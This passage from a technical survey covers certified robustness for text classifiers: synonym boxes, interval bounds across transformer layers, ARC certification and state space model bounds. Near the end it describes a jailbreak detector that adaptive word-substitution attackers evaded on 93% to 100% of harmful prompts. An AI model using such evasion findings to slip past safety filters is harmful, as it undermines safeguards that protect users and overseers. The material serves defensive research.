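| Cube, ±0.005 | 1.95 | 88.67 | 0.09 | 97.86 |
| Cube, ±0.05 | 38.47 | 0.00 | 28.49 | 5.00 |
| Box around rewordings | 47.67 | 1.80 | 28.74 | 50.09 |

The small cubes contain almost none of the rewordings, only 10 of 11,209 for the medical queries. Anyone who saw only the verification rate would still choose them, because that rate is very high.

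Boxes drawn around actual rewordings did better than cubes that held a similar share of the sentences. Adversarial training inside such boxes, together with a more precise verifier, raised the verified share to 45.12% for the robot questions and 82.24% for the medical queries. The coverage figures probably overstate how much these boxes cover, because the researchers built them from the same kinds of rewording that they used to measure coverage.

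A region can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a chatbot to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and one of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the listener is human. If both sentences lie in a verified region, the network is guaranteed to misclassify the second as a question about whether it is a robot.

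Boxes built from a synonym list contain every version of a text that the list allows, but it is unclear how many other rewordings the list leaves out. For example, Casadio and colleagues give "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" as two ways of asking the same thing, but synonym swaps can't turn one into the other. Jia and colleagues themselves call robustness to these swaps necessary but not sufficient for a model that understands language.

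Longer lists would not solve this. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that if any word may replace any other, the box at every position has to span the whole vocabulary. The bounds then cover every sentence of that length, so no proof can succeed. Their certificates for character edits need no list, but they also have to cover edits that change the meaning, such as "bad" to "sad".

### Lists that people can read and correct

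One clear advantage of a synonym list over a ball is that people can read it. If "wicked" should not replace "bad", an editor can remove it. A proof for the longer list also covers the shorter one, so existing certificates remain valid and the same network's certified accuracy cannot fall.

Subject experts can also write the list themselves. A clinic might approve a few dozen pairs such as "painkiller" and "analgesic", and ARC's rules extend this to phrases, as in the edits written for film reviews. The resulting guarantee is narrow, but the clinic can state it exactly and check it.

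Models may also be less vulnerable to word swaps when the list contains only true synonyms. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed that the meaning survived, its success rate against BERT on IMDB fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Removing only the stricter limit on word substitutions brought it back to 87.1%, so most of the attack's success depended on loose synonyms. If the same is true of LSTMs, most of the 12 points of clean accuracy they lose in certified training on IMDB is lost to protecting against swaps that no careful writer would make. Retraining the LSTM on a list that people had checked would show how much of that loss is necessary.

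## Does the method carry over to transformers and newer recurrent models?

Most of today's large language models are *transformers*, which pass all the words of a text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from other words to each word's vector. The network computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* vector for each word. For each pair of words, the score is the dot product of the first word's query and the second word's key. As in the attention described earlier, softmax turns the scores into weights, which are used here to average the values.

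Jia and colleagues gave interval rules for all these operations in 2019, but their classifier used attention only once, while transformers use it in every layer.

### Why intervals grow from layer to layer

Suppose two words both have the value 10, and their scores lie in [0, 1]. As in the earlier softmax example, the interval rule puts each weight in [0.27, 0.73]. Any weighted average of 10 and 10 is 10, so the output can't change, but the interval rules multiply each weight by 10 and add the results, which gives [5.4, 14.6].

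The intervals for the attention scores also widen quickly. Suppose a query and a key have 64 coordinates each, all between 0.9 and 1.1. Each product lies in [0.81, 1.21], so their sum lies in [51.8, 77.4]. Transformers divide this sum by the square root of the number of coordinates, which is 8 here, so the score lies in [6.5, 9.7]. Softmax takes exponentials of the scores, so a range of 3.2 can change one word's weight relative to another's by a factor of about 25.

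In a transformer's first layer, only the words with substitutes have boxes of nonzero width. Every word attends to those words, so the second layer's queries, keys and values have nonzero width at every position.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues measured the growth on small transformers with ordinary training in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). They looked for the largest change to one word's embedding at which they could still prove that the prediction stays the same. The table gives that change per coordinate for Yelp reviews, averaged over word positions in ten short texts. The last column gives the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that changes the prediction, so no sound method could certify a larger change.

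| Layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest damaging word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.013 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.006 | 0.187 |

The actual distance to a damaging word hardly changes with depth, but each added layer shrinks the distance that interval bounds can prove safe by a factor of at least 300. If this continued to the twelve layers of BERT-base, the provable distance would be below 10⁻³⁰.

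The linear bounds shrink by a factor of only two or three per layer. For a product $xy$ with $x$ in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, Shi and colleagues use the planes

$$l_y\,x + l_x\,y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y\,x + l_x\,y - l_x u_y.$$

The left side follows from $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$ and the right side from $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$. These formulas avoid the slow search for planes that POPQORN runs at every gate of an LSTM. Even so, Shi and colleagues left out BERT as too hard to verify tightly. They also removed the step in layer normalisation that divides a vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates, because it loosened the bounds.

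Certified training can narrow the intervals of a transformer, as it does for an LSTM, and Xu and colleagues trained transformers on SST2 this way. But when Zhao and colleagues applied the interval training of Jia and colleagues to BERT, they obtained no usable certificate for IMDB or Yelp (their table lists both as "N.A."). They explain that the bounds grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use. This is why CISS uses intervals only in its shallow encoder.

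### ARC on a transformer with one layer

BERT lets every word attend to the words on both sides. In *autoregressive* models such as GPT, each word attends only to itself and the words before it. Zhang points out that this order makes ARC possible again, because the vectors for the beginning of a text don't depend on what follows. ARC can therefore share one box among edited texts that have reached the same point with the same edits.

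The first of two remaining obstacles is that a transformer adds a *position encoding*, a vector that depends on a word's place in the text, to each embedding. If an attacker deletes "to" from "to the", "the" becomes the first word and needs the first position's encoding. ARC's table already records a word's place in both the original and the edited text, so Zhang uses the original place to find the word's embedding and adds the encoding for its place in the edited text.

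The second obstacle is that attention uses all earlier words, whereas an LSTM needs only its last state. Storing a box for every earlier key and value would take much more memory and would no longer enforce the limit on the number of edits. Suppose the text is "A B", and an attacker may replace either "A" with "a" or "B" with "b", but not both. After two words and one swap, the stored boxes must cover "a B" and "A b". The first box then contains both "A" and "a", and the second both "B" and "b", so together they also cover "a b", which requires two swaps.

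Zhang solves this by computing the attention output as a running average. Let $s_i$ be the score that the last word gives word $i$, and $v_i$ the value of word $i$. Starting from $g_1 = s_1$ and $f_1 = v_1$, the network computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
g_i &= \log\left(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\right),\\
f_i &= \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})\,v_i + \sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)\,f_{i-1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $g_i$ is the logarithm of the total weight so far, and $f_i$ is the weighted average of the values so far. For scores of 0, 1 and 0 and values of 2, 6 and 0, the average goes from 2 to 4.92 to 3.88, which is the ordinary attention output. The layer is now a pair of recurrent networks, with $g$ feeding into $f$. Zhang and co-authors also released this construction in a 2024 preprint, which describes the decoder as a two-layer recurrent network.

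The two σ terms always add up to 1, but interval arithmetic doesn't know that. Zhang therefore writes the same update in two other ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_i &= f_{i-1} + (v_i - f_{i-1})\,\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}),\\
f_i &= v_i + (f_{i-1} - v_i)\,\sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i).
\end{aligned}
$$

ARC computes an interval from each of the two forms and keeps the overlap. If the old average and the new value are both 10, either form gives exactly 10, while the ordinary rules give [5.4, 14.6]. If the old average lies in [9, 11] and the new value is 10, the first form gives [8.27, 11.73] and the second gives the true range, [9.27, 10.73].

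The construction uses the last word's query throughout, which works because the classifier reads only the last word's output. In a deeper transformer, the second layer would need the first layer's output at every position, each with its own query, so a single running average would not be enough. The step-by-step calculation is also slower than ordinary attention, which handles all the words in one matrix multiplication.

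Zhang tested a transformer with one layer, two attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel) and no layer normalisation. An attacker could duplicate up to two words and replace up to two with synonyms in each SST2 sentence. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | Certified | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | 9.1 | 63.3 |
| Augmentation | 80.5 | 9.0 | 67.3 |
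| HotFlip | 79.8 | 14.2 | 71.2 |
| ARC | 79.2 | 64.8 | 72.7 |

For the same edits, the LSTM trained with ARC had a certified accuracy of 58.7% (after Zhang's correction) and a robust accuracy of 64.0%. Zhang suggests that transformers may be more robust than LSTMs or easier to verify. Greater robustness fits the other rows too, since the transformer's robust accuracy was 6 to 9 points above the LSTM's with every kind of training. This may be because duplicating a word in an average only gives it more weight, whereas an LSTM processes the second copy from a new state.

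ARC's lead over HotFlip training in robust accuracy is only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance in a test set of this size; its large gain is in the robustness it can prove. The transformer was also almost five points less accurate than the ordinary LSTM to begin with, and Zhang describes the work as preliminary.

### What makes one attention head hard to certify

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies how far the output of a single attention head can move in a chosen direction. Ataei traces the difficulty to the score, in which a varying query multiplies varying keys, rather than to the softmax. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two words when the query and keys can both vary within boxes, but there is a fast exact method when the query is fixed.

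Ataei also shows that the exact worst case is easy to compute when each word comes from a list of substitutes, even if the query varies. This is a reason to use word lists instead of balls around embeddings, but the result applies directly only to the first layer. In the second layer, a word's vector depends on the choices at many positions, so its possible values no longer form a short list.

For the harder cases, Ataei bounds all the scores and values of an attention head in one optimisation problem. The error of this bound shrinks with the square of the permitted movement, so halving the movement cuts the error to about a quarter, while the output's true range roughly halves. With intervals the error only halves, so they overestimate the range by about the same proportion however small the edit is.

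Ataei tested the method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. On every head, it gave tighter bounds than two standard linear methods, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These bounds cover changes to the normalised vectors that enter a single head. They don't bound how much an edit to the text could change the model's final prediction, which would require following the edit through all 12 layers.

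### Recurrence without gates

*State space models* are recurrent networks that recent language models such as Mamba and Jamba use to process long texts cheaply. The simplest kind has no gates, activation functions or attention:

$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + B\,u_t, \qquad s_T = C\,x_T + D\,u_T,$$

where $u_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, $x_t$ is the state and $s_T$ is the final score. The matrices are the same at every step, which makes the model *time-invariant*. Substituting each state into the next gives

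$$s_T = D\,u_T + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C A^{T-t} B\,u_t.$$

Each word adds its own amount to the score, regardless of the other words. We can therefore find the worst text that a synonym list permits by picking the most damaging word at each position separately, without interval bounds or search. But the classifier is very limited, because "good" adds the same amount even when it follows "not".

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, certifies such a classifier by passing boxes through it one step at a time. Every coordinate of every embedding may move by up to δ. If $w_t$ lists the radii of the state's intervals and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, the radius rule gives

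$$w_t = |A|\,w_{t-1} + \delta\,|B|\,\mathbf{1}.$$

Let $\lVert A \rVert_\infty$ be the largest row sum of $|A|$. If it is below 1, the existing radii shrink at each step before the new word widens them, so they stay bounded for texts of any length.

Thapliyal goes too far in calling these boxes exact and in presenting the condition as the dividing line between networks that we can certify and those we can't. Multiplying the rotation matrix from earlier by 0.9 gives a matrix whose largest row sum is 1.26, so if each step adds δ to both radii, the box reaches about ten million times δ after 64 steps. But the matrix shortens every difference between states by a tenth, so the true states never move more than about 14δ. The sum above would give the exact range of the score, because it multiplies the matrices together before taking absolute values.

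Even the boxes can stay bounded when the largest row sum is 1 or more. For example, a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.6) and (0, 0.5) has a largest row sum of 1.1, but if each step adds δ to both radii, they settle at 4.4δ and 2δ. Keeping every row sum below 1 is therefore a useful sufficient condition, but a certificate doesn't require it.

Thapliyal trained a classifier on 10,000 online comments to label them toxic or not. It had 8 state values and 32-dimensional embeddings, and read at most 64 words of each comment. Training minimised the ordinary loss plus a penalty of $\lambda \max(0, \lVert A \rVert_\infty - 1)$, without using an interval bound on the loss. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified comments that Thapliyal could certify.

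| δ | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2 | 41.0 |
| 0.0005 | 36.9 | 9.7 |
| 0.001 | 25.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.002 | 12.7 | 0.0 |

The penalty reduced the row sum from 1.091 to just under 1, where the penalty's gradient vanishes. This small change compounds at each step, so over 64 steps a row sum of 1.091 lets the radii reach about 2,900 times what one word adds, compared with about 60 times for a row sum of 0.998.

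The size of the benefit is uncertain. For the networks trained with the penalty, Thapliyal reports a standard deviation of 0.24, with no unit, over three training runs at the smallest δ. If that is a fraction, it equals 24 percentage points, more than the 18-point difference between the columns.

At a δ of 0.001, the score's interval extended 0.11 to 0.18 on either side for most comments, while the average score of a correctly classified toxic comment was only 0.14. Thapliyal could certify 11.8% of the toxic comments at that δ and attributes this to small margins rather than loose bounds. But that conclusion assumes the boxes are exact. Computing the range from the sum would show how much of the interval's width reflects the score's true range.

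These changes are also very small compared with the distances between words. A δ of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it, and 0.001 reaches only the closest synonyms.

Thapliyal then built a larger detector, with 54,049 parameters, for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety rules. It takes word vectors from the Mamba-130M model but runs none of that model's layers. The formal results don't cover this detector. It caught every jailbreak in a fixed test set. But when attackers could replace words in response to its scores, they succeeded on 93% of direct harmful requests without access to its weights and on all of them with access.

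A simple weighted sum of the averaged word vectors detected harmful prompts at least as well. The interval rule for weighted sums would give the exact range of this detector's output, although Thapliyal says the detector can't provide a formal guarantee.

### Gates that depend on the word

In Mamba, the current input determines how quickly the state fades. Each number in the state follows its own recurrence, which Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write as

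$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - a_t)\,c_t, \qquad a_t = e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}.$$

The network computes the *timescale* $\Delta_t$ and the target $c_t$ from the input, while the rate λ is fixed after training. When the timescale is large, the new target replaces most of the old state. The released Mamba code uses a slightly different input term, which the paper treats separately.

This gate brings back the main difficulty of the LSTM, because the update multiplies quantities that can all vary. The update also has the same form as Zhang's running average for attention, so separate intervals for $a_t$ and $1 - a_t$ would again allow values that don't add up to 1.

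Humphries and Midgley compare two runs of this recurrence, one on the original input and one on an altered input. An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues grows with the length of the input unless the timescale has a positive minimum. Humphries and Midgley avoid this by measuring the change in timescale as a ratio. If the two timescales differ by at most a factor of $e^\rho$, the gates satisfy

$$|a_t - \tilde{a}_t| \le (e^\rho - 1)(1 - a_t),$$

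where the tilde marks the altered run. A step that lets in little new input therefore also adds little error. Suppose the targets differ by at most η and those of the altered run stay between −M and M. If both runs start from the same state in that range, the gap between them obeys

$$|h_t - \tilde{h}_t| \le a_t\,|h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_{t-1}| + (1 - a_t)\,E, \qquad E = \eta + 2M(e^\rho - 1).$$

The right side is a weighted average of the old gap and $E$, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds $E$, however long the input is. With $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the limit is 0.21. The researchers also construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to 0.10, so no bound based on the same three numbers could be much more than twice as tight.

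The bound for one recurrence is therefore fairly tight, but the bound for a whole layer is not. Humphries and Midgley used ordinary training to teach two small models, each with two Mamba layers, to predict share prices from one day of trading data. Their bounds on how fast a layer's output can change were 300,000 to 3.2 million times the fastest change that gradient attacks found.

Most of that looseness comes from requiring the bound to hold for every possible input. Bounds computed for small changes around a particular input were at most 12.7 times what the attacks found. A text certificate needs only this kind of bound, since it concerns one review at a time. Training might reduce the remaining factor, as it does for LSTMs, but neither this paper nor Thapliyal's trains a network on its bound.

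### How large a model has a deterministic certificate?

None of these works gives a deterministic certificate for the final answer of a full pretrained language model. The deepest transformers that Shi and colleagues certified from input to answer had three layers, with about 1.6 million weights apart from the embeddings. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has about 85 million weights in its layers. The three-layer certificates also cover only small movements of one or two word vectors in short texts. Among these works, only Zhang's gives a deterministic certificate for edits that change a text's length, and it does so for a single layer.

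Someone who needs a deterministic guarantee today therefore has to train a small classifier for the purpose. The classifier can screen text before it enters a large language model, but the guarantee covers only the classifier's label, not what the language model writes.
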